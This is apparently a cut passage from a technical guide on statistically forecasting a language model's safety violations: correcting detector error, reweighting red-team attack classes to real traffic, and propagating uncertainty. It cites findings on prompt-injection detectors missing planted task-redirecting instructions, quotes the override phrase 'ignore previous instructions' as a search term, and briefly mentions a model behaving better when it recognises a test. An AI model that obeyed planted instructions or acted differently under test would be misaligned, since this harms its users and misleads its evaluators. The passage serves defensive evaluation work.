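This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied the adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for a language model used as a grader, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from outputs that people have labelled.

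The correction works well when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. A classifier flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. On 200 skills with known labels, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. The corrected share was 26.5%, close to the flagged share because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

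When the malicious share is 0.1%, small errors in the assumed specificity greatly change the same formula's estimate. In the table below, the flag rate is always 0.38% and the sensitivity 80%, and only the assumed specificity changes.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated *p* | Malicious requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 99.62% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.7% | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 99.8% | 0.23% | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.35% | 35,000 |
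| 100% | 0.48% | 48,000 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity more than doubles the estimate. A much larger error in the sensitivity has a smaller effect. If the sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, *p* would rise only from 0.10% to 0.13%.

The formula gives a negative share when specificity is below 99.62%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate is lower than the false alarm rate, which is 3.2% in that case. A zero obtained this way means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags, and it is not evidence that attacks are absent.

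To estimate *p* to within 0.05 percentage points, the developer needs to know the specificity to within about 0.04 points, which takes about 72,000 requests known to be benign. Labelling about 15,000 random requests would measure *p* itself with the same precision. The correction therefore saves work only if known-benign requests are easy to collect, for example from a group of trusted staff, and staff may not write like customers.

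A detector that flagged none of 1,000 benign requests could still have a specificity as low as 99.7%, so the estimated share of malicious inputs could lie anywhere from 0.10% to 0.48%. Rafe and Das's labelled sample contained no false positives, so resampling it would have produced a specificity of exactly 100% every time and hidden this uncertainty. They instead drew the specificity from a probability distribution that allows for errors absent from the sample, and repeated the whole calculation 2,000 times to get an interval.

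The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, causes trouble of its own when it is small. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The same work considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust them:

p = share labelled malicious in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

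The weight λ depends on how closely the flags follow the labels, and is about 0.21 in the invented example. Suppose people label 10,000 random requests and find 10 malicious ones, and the detector flags 0.45% of this sample but 0.38% of all traffic. The sample probably contains slightly too many attacks, so the estimate falls from 0.10% to about 0.085%. This method needs no separate measurement of specificity, but because so many of the flags here are false alarms, it would shorten the interval from the random sample by only about 9%.

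When a detector flags nothing, correcting for its sensitivity still gives an estimate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that graded conversations in a live transaction service and caught about 20% of problems. In one batch, it flagged none of the problems present. The paper's conclusion that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate is slightly too strong when the sensitivity is known. Zero flags in 10,000 requests at a sensitivity of 20% still imply that *p* is below about 0.15%. But the developer usually doesn't know whether the 20% applies to the attacks in this month's traffic.

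### When the detector meets unfamiliar attacks

A detector's sensitivity depends on which attacks arrive. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how much it can vary, using three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each flagging threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of a set of benign prompts, then kept that threshold fixed and ran the detector on other kinds of attacks and benign text.

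| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of attacks missed** | | | |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Injections typed as prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that redirect the task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| **Share of benign text flagged** | | | |
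| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts containing suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 catches 99% of jailbreak prompts but 31% of the task-redirecting instructions. A developer who measured its sensitivity on jailbreaks and applied it to those instructions would underestimate *p* by a factor of about three, even with the correct false-alarm rate.

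The false-alarm rate also varies with the type of input. Suppose the developer corrects with ProtectAI-v2's figures for typed prompts, a sensitivity of 45.2% and a specificity of 99%, but runs the detector on documents. It flags 39.7% of documents that contain no attack, so a set of only such documents would get an estimated malicious share of 88%. Using the correct figures for documents doesn't fix the estimate, because there the detector flags benign text more often than task-redirecting attacks. The formula's denominator is then negative and the result is meaningless.

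Biswas took all his planted attacks from one collection, with 60 in the scam group and 150 in the task-redirecting group. He always placed the instruction at the end of the document, so the exact percentages may not hold for other attacks or placements. But the spread between rows is too wide to be sampling error, and three detectors from two vendors all did poorly on the same kind of attack.

The bias from missed new attacks has a simple form. If the false alarm rate is right and only the sensitivity has changed, then

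estimated p = true p × (actual sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (assumed sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 malicious requests are of a new kind that the detector catches 10% of the time, while it catches 80% of the others. Its sensitivity is now 52%, but the developer still assumes 80% and so estimates *p* at 0.065%. If the new kind keeps spreading, the estimate will fall further while the true number of attacks stays the same, and the developer may conclude that attackers are losing interest.

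There is no sign that detectors mostly miss attacks that don't work, which would make this matter less. Biswas ran the planted attacks against two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, and about two in five succeeded. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI-v2 missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the rates were 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in every comparison.

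Moving the threshold didn't fix these three detectors. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the benign documents, the detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the planted attacks. He also asked a general language model whether each text contained an injection. At its original threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the task-redirecting instructions, but its scores ranked attacks above benign documents about 91% of the time. For a detector like that, a new threshold chosen on current traffic could recover much of the lost sensitivity.

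### Auditing flagged and unflagged requests separately

A stratified audit uses the detector to decide where people should read, without relying on any earlier measurement of its accuracy. The developer splits the traffic into flagged and unflagged requests, has people label a random sample of each, and weights the results by the size of the two groups:

p = f × (malicious share of flagged) + (1 − f) × (malicious share of unflagged)

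In the example, human reviewers would find about 211 malicious requests among 1,000 flagged ones. This scales up to about 8,000 attacks among all 37,970 flagged requests, with an interval of roughly 7,000 to 9,000. They would find about 2 among 10,000 unflagged requests, which scales up to 2,000 attacks, but with an interval of 240 to 7,200. Together, the two samples give an interval for *p* of about 0.08% to 0.15%, compared with 0.05% to 0.18% from a simple random sample that takes nearly as much reading.

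Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged requests, because each attack found there represents about 1,000 others. These requests are worth reading, even though more than 99.9% are benign and the work is dull, because they contain one attack in five. Even if readers found no attacks in a sample of 10,000, as many as 3,000 could remain. The new kinds of attack that make the correction formula fail also end up among the unflagged requests, where readers have a chance of finding them.

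Rafe and Das did this type of audit for a target almost exactly as rare as the one in the invented example. A search for words such as "pregnan" and "trimester" flagged 6,840 of the 5,018,079 crash reports. A classifier read every flagged report and confirmed 5,333. People then labelled a sample of those reports to measure the classifier's errors and found very few. To check for reports the word search had missed, the same classifier read 499,306 of the unflagged reports, and people checked all its positive and borderline answers. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

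They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only within the flagged reports, 78% of which were genuine, and added the estimated misses afterwards. They write that applying it to the full five million would have been "invalid rather than merely imprecise". A developer can copy the design but shouldn't expect as narrow an interval. Unlike police officers writing about a pregnancy, attackers disguise what they are doing, so a classifier reading unflagged requests could miss the same attacks that the first detector missed. People therefore have to read at least some of the unflagged requests without a classifier's help.

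Auditors with a limited budget often concentrate on requests that the detector scored just below its threshold. Rafe and Das sampled such borderline cases heavily within their flagged reports and corrected for it by weighting. If auditors read one in ten requests from some band of scores, each attack found there counts as ten. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but borderline requests may be the wrong place to look for missed attacks. Biswas found that the attacks detectors missed had average scores between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below thresholds that were themselves close to zero. An audit therefore has to include many requests that the detector scored as almost certainly safe.

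Another shortcut is to run two detectors and infer the number of missed attacks from their overlap, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one detector finds 8,000 attacks, another finds 5,000 and 4,000 are found by both, the estimated total is 8,000 × 5,000 / 4,000 = 10,000. Rafe and Das note that the method assumes independent sources and cases that are all equally easy to catch. Detectors that tend to miss the same attacks break both assumptions. Suppose that each detector catches 90% of the easy attacks and 10% of the hard ones, and that 10,000 attacks are split evenly between the two kinds. Each detector finds 5,000 attacks, with 4,100 in common, and the formula gives about 6,100 instead of 10,000.

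### Borrowing a figure from elsewhere

A product that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample, so its developer has to use a malicious-input share measured elsewhere. The best source is usually an earlier or similar product of the same company, because the developer can audit its logs. Published measurements can also help, but the developer has to check what was counted in each one and what the count was divided by.

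The most detailed published count is of instructions planted on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They checked the 27,860 matches and discarded more than half, mostly because the page discussed such attacks rather than attempting one. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or one in 87,000.

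If an agent read 20 pages per request, picked at random from this archive, it would encounter planted instructions in about 0.016% of requests, a sixth of the share in the invented example. The true figure could be higher. A search for known English phrases misses instructions that are disguised or written in other languages, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. A site can also show planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents.

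Other facts could lower the estimate. At least 5,408 of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical fields that a server sends with a page, and an agent that receives only the page's text does not receive them. Khodayari and colleagues also found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, with exceptions such as job listings and shopping. A developer should therefore weight sites by how often the agent will visit them, as software testers weight inputs by an operational profile.

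The figure also depends on the security policy. Khodayari and colleagues sorted a wider collection of 15,387 planted instructions by purpose, including some found by two services that scan internet-facing servers. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Thousands were defensive, for instance telling AI systems not to reuse personal information. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and 157 were meant to make the model run commands such as deleting files. All of the instructions count if the policy forbids acting on any instruction planted in a page, but only about 1% count if it covers just leaks and destructive commands, which lowers the rate to something like one page in 11 million.

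A borrowed *p* should be multiplied by an *a* measured on the same kind of attack. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these planted instructions. The closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. Multiplying the web's share of planted instructions by a 4% failure rate from a test suite of stronger attacks would overstate the violations.

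*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes repeated searches of the same archive, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google's researchers also found that most raw matches were benign, and that the malicious ones were mostly simple experiments and pranks by individual site owners. Malicious finds rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *p* can't be estimated from the post because it doesn't include a count of malicious pages, but the increase suggests that a value of *p* borrowed from another study could be out of date within months.

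| Measurement | Denominator | Can it serve as *p*? |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues: 9,676 pages with planted instructions | 1.2 billion web addresses | As a lower bound per page, after weighting by the sites an agent visits |
| Khodayari and colleagues: 285 hosts with planted instructions | 24.8 million hosts | Only if the agent reads about one page per site |
| Google: 32% more malicious finds in three months | Not given | No, but it indicates growth |
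| *Agent Skills in the Wild*: 26.5% of skills vulnerable | Agent skills | No, because a vulnerable skill need not be malicious |

An AI company's threat report may count banned accounts or describe individual operations, but nobody can turn those counts into a share of requests without knowing the total traffic and how many requests each account sent. A public chat dataset can provide a share because its total number of conversations or messages is known. However, its "harmful" label may include insults or sexual content that a security policy doesn't cover, and the people who contribute chats may behave differently from paying customers. A developer can use such a share to choose a range to try in the formula, but should replace it with an estimate from an audit once the product has users.

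### Bursts, drift and busy accounts

A monthly forecast needs only the average *p*, but attacks don't arrive evenly. Suppose half of the 10,000 malicious requests in the example came on two days. On those days *p* would be about 0.75%, and on the other 28 it would be about 0.05%. A developer who sampled a single day would get either about half the monthly average or more than seven times it, so the sample has to be spread over the whole month.

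A few accounts may also send most of the attacks. Suppose 200,000 accounts send an average of 50 requests each, and 100 of those accounts send all the attacks, 100 attacks each. To see each request in context, a developer might read every request from 200 random accounts, or about 10,000 requests. Nine times out of ten, this sample would include no attacking account, and the developer would estimate *p* at zero. Otherwise it would usually include one, and the estimate would be about 1%, ten times too high. Drawing individual requests at random from all accounts avoids this problem.

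When a few accounts send most of the attacks, next month's *p* is also harder to predict. Suppose ten accounts had sent all the attacks, 1,000 each, and the number of such accounts varied by chance around ten from month to month. Most months would then have between 4 and 17 of them, and *p* would range from 0.04% to 0.17%. Knowing last month's *p* exactly would not narrow that range.

Planted instructions are similarly concentrated. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and that one template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts. An agent's *p* could rise suddenly if its users started visiting one of those hosts.

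The same work contains mixed evidence on how long such instructions last. Of the affected pages in Common Crawl that also had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions then. But when the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions embedded in visible or hidden page elements were gone, including some in job listings and forms that no longer existed. The total number of instructions can therefore stay stable while many are removed and replaced by new ones.

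Small weekly samples won't quickly reveal a change in the malicious share *p*. A person who labels 2,500 requests a week would expect to find two or three attacks, and five if *p* doubled, but chance could easily produce that difference. The detector's flag rate is a poor measure of the level of *p* but responds well to changes in it. In a week with 2.5 million requests, doubling *p* would raise the number of flags from about 9,500 to 11,500, while chance alone moves it by about 200 either way.

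Benign traffic can cause the same rise. If a security course sets an exercise on prompt injection and specificity falls from 99.7% to 99.62%, the detector will also raise about 2,000 extra flags. Reading 200 flagged requests is enough to tell the two causes apart, because the malicious share would rise from 21% to about 35% if the extra requests were attacks and fall to about 17% if they were benign. If the detector misses the new attacks, the flag rate won't change, so reviewers also have to read some unflagged requests each week.

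## Scaling the failure rates to real traffic

In the invented example, the 4% malicious failure rate is an average over the attacks the developer happened to put in the battery. Real attackers send a different mixture, so the developer should recalculate *a* for that mixture before combining it with *p* and *b*.

### Reweighting the attack classes

Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the battery belong to three classes. Crude attacks just ask for something forbidden or tell the model to ignore its instructions. Known templates are published tricks that anyone can copy. Optimised attacks are those a skilled person or a program has refined by trial and error.

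| Attack class | Attacks in the battery | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Known templates | 300 | 8 | 2.7% |
| Optimised | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Optimised attacks are a fifth of the battery and cause three quarters of its failures. To get the rate for real traffic, the developer multiplies each class's failure rate, a_i, by that class's share of real attacks, s_i, and adds the results:

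a = Σ s_i × a_i

If an audit of the traffic finds that 90% of attacks are crude, 9% use known templates and 1% are optimised, then

a = 0.90 × 0.4% + 0.09 × 2.67% + 0.01 × 15% = 0.75%

and the 10,000 malicious requests a month cause 75 violations instead of 400. A service with more valuable secrets might attract a mix of 40%, 10% and 50%. Then *a* is 7.9% and the same number of malicious requests causes about 793 violations. The model and its test results are the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

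The forecast for all violations rises much less, from 2,073 to 2,791 a month, because benign requests account for 1,998 of them under either mix.

Most of the difference comes from the share of optimised attacks. Each percentage point of attacks that moves from crude to optimised adds about 15 violations a month. That share is also hard to measure when it is small. If auditors sort 200 real attacks into classes and find two optimised ones, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, and a share of 3.6% would add nearly 40 violations to the 75.

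*Agent Skills in the Wild* reports both a reweighted rate and a measurement of the whole population, so the two can be compared. In the sample chosen for detailed study, 40% of the skills came with scripts, compared with 11.5% of all skills. The sample also drew equally from two online collections, although one held 64% of the skills. In this sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Reweighting by scripts and source lowered this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that the researchers' classifier had flagged in the full dataset.

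Figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that no single factor can replace the classes when converting test rates to real ones. On OpenAI's hand-picked prompts, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden violent content 16.9% of the time. In real traffic it did so in 13.7 out of 100,000 responses, about 1,200 times less often. For sexual content, the two rates were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a factor of only 61. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the test rate was 0.0%, but the model produced such content in 4.6 and 11.4 out of 100,000 real responses, respectively.

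Any estimate of failures in real traffic assumes a mix of prompts, even if the developer doesn't choose one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of incidents by averaging a model's failure rate over 90 prompts, weighted equally, and multiplying by the number of requests. The result is a forecast for a service whose users send those 90 prompts equally often.

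### Weighting individual inputs

The same correction can be made by giving each test input a weight, equal to its class's share of real attacks divided by its class's share of the battery. For the first traffic mix, a crude attack gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, a known template 0.3 and an optimised attack 0.05. The 40 failures then count as

2 × 1.8 + 8 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.05 = 7.5

failures in 1,000 attacks, or 0.75% again. Survey statisticians call this poststratification. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, prove that the two calculations always agree, and point out that the weights have a practical advantage because analysts can reuse them for other outcomes. A developer could use one set of weights to forecast both leaked passwords and deleted files.

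Weights also work without classes. If q(x) is the probability that an attack drawn from traffic is x, and t(x) is the probability that an attack drawn from the test distribution is x, the importance weight of x is q(x) / t(x), and

a = (1/n) × Σ [q(x_i) / t(x_i)] × y_i

where y_i is 1 if the model committed a violation on input x_i and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses weights of this type to adjust a language model's scores to the inputs expected in deployment.

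Nobody knows the probability of a particular prompt, but *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes a way to estimate the weights without it. The method trains a classifier to tell test cases from real ones, then weights each test case by the classifier's odds that it came from real traffic. If the classifier has seen equal numbers of both and gives an attack a 75% chance of coming from traffic, the weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. However, the classifier needs many real attacks to learn from, and a random sample of 10,000 requests in the example contains about ten, so using a few broad classes is usually more practical.

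Classes get harder to weight when they combine several attributes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* multiplies a weight for the source of a skill by a weight for whether it has scripts, which is exact only if the two attributes are unrelated. Attributes of attacks are often related. If 1% of real attacks are optimised and 10% arrive through web pages, the share that is both could be 0.1% if the attributes are independent, or 1% if every optimised attack comes through a web page. For this reason, Oh and colleagues ask for the share of each combination. When analysts know only the separate totals, they can use raking, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until each attribute matches its known total.

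### The two conditions

Reweighting gives the right answer under two conditions:

1. Within each class, the model is as likely to fail in the test as in traffic.
2. Every class that occurs in traffic also appears in the battery.

Steingrimsson and colleagues state both formally. Let Y be the outcome, X the class, and S the source of the input, with S = 1 for the test and S = 0 for traffic. Then the conditions are

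P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X, S = 0)

P(S = 1 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs in traffic

A developer can check the second condition by sorting real attacks into classes and looking for one that the battery lacks. The first condition is harder to check. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) explains that nobody can test it without outcomes from the target population, and a developer has none before release. Weights correct only for a different mixture of inputs, so the estimate can still be off if the model responds differently to the same class of input.

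Writing all the attacks in a class in the same style can break the first condition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewording of a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If the battery's 500 crude attacks came from three testers with similar habits, 0.4% may be the failure rate for those testers' phrasing and not for crude attacks in general.

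The condition also fails if the model recognises the test and behaves better in it. Oh and colleagues cover this with a separate requirement that being in the sample must not change the outcome. Their example is people who lose weight because they know a health screening is coming.

They also show how much error can remain after reweighting, even when it is calculated correctly. In a study of about 10,000 Koreans aged 40 to 69, 25.7% smoked. The study had too many older people, so they reweighted it to match the census by age and sex, and the figure rose to 26.5%. A nationally representative survey of the same age group found 29.7%. The reweighting closed only a fifth of the gap, presumably because the participants also differed from other Koreans in ways that age and sex don't capture. Oh and colleagues advise researchers to say which attributes they have adjusted for, and not to claim that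 the sample now represents the population. A developer could similarly describe a forecast as "adjusted for attack class".

The developer needs to adjust for an attribute only if it affects the failure rate and is distributed differently in the battery than in traffic. If attacks in Spanish succeed as often as attacks in English, the developer can ignore language even if the battery contains no Spanish. Unnecessary attributes do harm because they divide the tests into tiny groups. Three levels of strength, five languages and four tools make 60 combinations, so the 1,000 attacks average fewer than 17 per combination.

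### Large weights and small classes

When a few tests carry most of the weight, a large battery can provide as little information as a small one. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all weights are equal, this is simply the number of tests. For the traffic mix with 90% crude attacks, it is about 607.

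The loss would be much worse if the developer had written mostly clever attacks, as is common. In a battery with 50 crude attacks, 300 known templates and 650 optimised ones, each crude attack would get a weight of 18, and the effective sample size would be 62. If the true failure rate on crude attacks were 0.4%, the model would pass all 50 about four times in five, and the developer would forecast about 39 malicious violations a month. Most of the rest of the time, the model would fail on one, and the forecast would be about 219. The correct forecast is 75, which no number of crude failures would produce.

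Published test suites often have classes this small. *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on computer-use agents, reports success rates for 50 cases in seven categories. Three categories have only two to four cases each, so changing one outcome would move that category's rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. If one of those categories made up 30% of the attacks on a real service, changing one outcome would move *a* by 7.5 to 15 points.

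Kish's formula uses only the weights, not the test results. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That isn't true of attacks, because the classes have very different failure rates. For the original battery, the formula gives almost the same effective sample size for both traffic mixes, 607 and 624. But if the developer calculates the variance class by class, the battery gives as precise an estimate as about 1,030 randomly chosen real attacks under the mostly crude mix, and only about 450 under the mix with 50% optimised attacks. The estimate is more precise under the first mix because the heavy weights are on crude attacks, which nearly always have the same result, while the second mix puts them on optimised attacks, whose results vary more.

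Even 1,030 attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate below 1% precisely. The crude class had only two failures in 500 attacks, so the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. With 9,000 crude attacks a month, that is between 4 and 129 violations a month.

The developer can limit the weights when designing the battery. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive sampling, in which most tests concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures but a fixed fraction follows the real distribution. If a fifth of the attacks in the battery follow the expected traffic mix, no attack can have a weight above five, however the developer chooses the rest. This limit depends on the expected mix being right, so a developer who is unsure of it should spread that fifth more evenly over the classes.

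### Attacks that the battery doesn't contain

No weight can fix a class with no tests, since there are no results to multiply. The developer can still bound its contribution, because its failure rate must be between 0% and 100%. If a share u of real attacks belongs to untested classes and a_t is the reweighted rate for the tested ones, then

(1 − u) × a_t ≤ a ≤ (1 − u) × a_t + u

Suppose 2% of real attacks, or 200 malicious requests a month, hide instructions in images, and the battery has only text. Under the mostly crude mix, the other 9,800 malicious requests cause about 74 violations, so the total is between 74 and 274. The developer can leave image attacks untested if 274 violations a month would be acceptable. Otherwise, a small test can narrow the range. If 100 independent image attacks produced no failures, the most violations that the class could plausibly add would fall from 200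 to about six.

A reasonable guess for the untested class's failure rate is the rate of the most similar tested class. Using the 15% for optimised attacks would add 30 violations. This estimate isn't a bound, and a report should say that the rate was measured on a different class.

A developer can also narrow the forecast to violations from text attacks and say prominently that the figure leaves out images. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, a paper on medical trials, recommends a similar narrowing when some patients in the target population could never have joined the trial.

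Some attack classes may be missing from both the test suite and the audit. If auditors sort 200 randomly chosen real attacks and all of them belong to tested classes, up to about 1.5% of attacks, or 150 requests a month, could still belong to untested ones. Auditors would have to read about 200,000 random requests to find 200 attacks. Using a detector would reduce the reading, but it may miss unfamiliar attacks.

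### Reweighting benign uses

Benign requests also differ in risk, and the developer can reweight *b* in the same way. Suppose the 5,000 benign inputs are 4,000 questions, with no failures, and 1,000 tool-use tasks, with one failure. If tool-use tasks are 20% of benign traffic, as they are in the battery, *b* remains 0.02%. If they are 60%, *b* is 0.06% and the forecast for benign violations triples to about 6,000 a month. If they are 5%, the forecast falls to about 500.

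These forecasts all depend on one failure. At a 60% share, the exact interval for tool tasks alone runs from about 150 to 33,000 violations a month. Splitting the benign inputs further would make the groups even smaller, with still only one failure among them. For such cases, Oh and colleagues mention multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates all the class rates with one statistical model before weighting them. The estimates for small classes then use information from larger ones, though a single failure provides very little.

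A developer who sampled the benign inputs at random from real requests doesn't need weights at first, because the mix already matches real traffic. Weights become useful when the traffic changes, for example after a new feature sends many more requests through tools.

The worst-case bound that worked for an untested attack class is too loose to be useful for an untested benign use. If 1% of benign requests involve a new spreadsheet tool that the battery leaves out, counting all 99,900 of those monthly requests as violations gives a bound more than 40 times the whole forecast. After 300 tests of the tool without a violation, the bound would be about 1,000, and after 5,000 it would be about 60. Forecasting the total therefore requires far more testing of a new feature for ordinary users than of a new attack of similar relative frequency.

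### Carrying the uncertainty through

The forecast combines several uncertain numbers. They are unlikely to all be at the upper ends of their intervals, so setting them all that high exaggerates the uncertainty. Under the mostly crude mix, doing so would give about 360 malicious violations a month, whereas simulation gives a more sensible upper end of about 200.

To simulate the forecast, the developer replaces each measured rate with a distribution of plausible values. For a rate with k failures in n independent tests, Feng and colleagues use the standard result that a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, updated with the test results, becomes

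Beta(α + k, β + n − k)

The starting values α and β represent what the developer believed before the test. Setting both to ½ is a common neutral choice, called the Jeffreys prior. It has the useful effect that a class with no failures gets a small positive rate instead of exactly zero. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Draw *p* from Beta(10.5, 9,990.5), if the estimate comes from 10 malicious requests in a random sample of 10,000.
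2. Draw the three class rates from Beta(2.5, 498.5), Beta(8.5, 292.5) and Beta(30.5, 170.5), and combine them with the traffic shares to get *a*.
3. Draw *b* from Beta(1.5, 4,999.5) and calculate r = p × a + (1 − p) × b.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times, sort the values of *r*, and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

For the mostly crude mix, this gives a range of about 300 to 9,400 violations a month, which includes the estimate of 2,073. The draws average about 3,100, higher than the estimate mainly because the prior adds half a failure to the one benign failure the developer observed.

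Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about *b*. If the developer knew that *b* was exactly 0.02%, the range would shrink to roughly 2,030 to 2,200. If they knew *p* and every class rate exactly but were still unsure of *b*, the range would be about 290 to 9,400, almost as wide as before.

The exact interval for *b* gives about 50 to 11,000 benign violations a month, which is wider than the 220 to 9,300 from the draws. A developer who needs the exact interval's guaranteed coverage should report it next to the simulated total.

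More benign tests therefore remain the best use of the testing budget. With 77,000 of them, the range for the simulated total under the mostly crude mix would narrow to roughly 1,200 to 3,200. After that, the priorities depend on the traffic. If half the real attacks are optimised, *p* becomes the main source of uncertainty about malicious violations. Its standard error is about 31% of its value, compared with 16% for *a*. In that case, the developer should read more traffic before writing more attacks.

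The simulation includes only uncertainty from limited sample sizes. It treats the traffic shares as known, the grader as perfect and the tests as independent. To account for uncertainty in the traffic shares, the developer can also draw them at random in the simulation, or run the calculation separately for several traffic mixes. Separate runs are better when the developer is unsure who will attack the product, because they can't determine that from a sample of last month's attacks.

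The simulation also doesn't cover the two conditions for reweighting, but the developer can test how much they matter. If real attacks in every class succeeded twice as often as in the battery, the mostly crude forecast would rise from 2,073 to 2,148. The total changes little because malicious violations are a small part of it, but a forecast of malicious violations alone would double.

### The break-even share

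Whether attacks or ordinary use cause more violations depends on all three inputs. The two are equal when

p × a = (1 − p) × b

Solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

p = b / (a + b)

Above this share, attacks cause most of the violations. When *b* is 0.02%, the threshold is 0.25% if *a* is 7.9%, about 0.5% if *a* is 4%, and about 2.6% if *a* is 0.75%. It rises as *a* falls because weaker attacks must be more common to cause as many violations. The malicious share in the example, 0.1%, is below all three thresholds.

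A developer can make this comparison before launch because it doesn't require a count of requests. It can also show when a decision doesn't depend on a precise estimate of *p*. For example, if the break-even share is 2.6% and nobody expects more than 1% of requests to be malicious, work on benign failures will prevent more violations than equally effective work on attacks, whether *p* is 0.1% or 0.3%.

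However, the break-even share is only as reliable as *b*. With *a* at 4%, the share runs from about 0.013% to 2.7% over the exact interval for *b*, a range that includes 0.1%. Benign violations outnumber malicious ones in about 99% of simulated draws under the mostly crude mix, 93% under the battery's own mix and 84% when half the attacks are optimised. A developer can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, that ordinary use is the larger source of violations.

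### Reporting the forecast

A forecast report should list each input with its interval and source, so that readers who disagree with a number can replace it and redo the calculation. The inputs for the invented example are below, with exact 95% intervals.

| Input | Estimate | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 10,000,000 | – | Usage logs |
| Malicious share, *p* | 0.10% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 10 malicious requests in a random sample of 10,000 |
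| Failure rate, crude attacks | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% | 2 failures in 500 tests |
| Failure rate, known templates | 2.7% | 1.2% to 5.2% | 8 failures in 300 tests |
| Failure rate, optimised attacks | 15% | 10% to 21% | 30 failures in 200 tests |
| Benign failure rate, *b* | 0.02% | 0.0005% to 0.11% | 1 failure in 5,000 tests |

The results below are for three attack mixes, each written as the percentages of crude, template and optimised attacks. Simulated 95% ranges are in brackets. The developer should say which mix they think is most likely and why, and list any class of input that the test suite leaves out.

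| Scenario | Attack mix | *a* | Malicious violations a month | All violations a month | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly crude attacks | 90 / 9 / 1 | 0.75% | 75 (30 to 200) | 2,073 (300 to 9,400) | 2.6% |
| Same mix as the battery | 50 / 30 / 20 | 4% | 400 (200 to 780) | 2,398 (600 to 9,800) | 0.5% |
| Half optimised attacks | 40 / 10 / 50 | 7.9% | 793 (380 to 1,530) | 2,791 (950 to 10,200) | 0.25% |

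## Repeated attempts and failures too rare to see in testing

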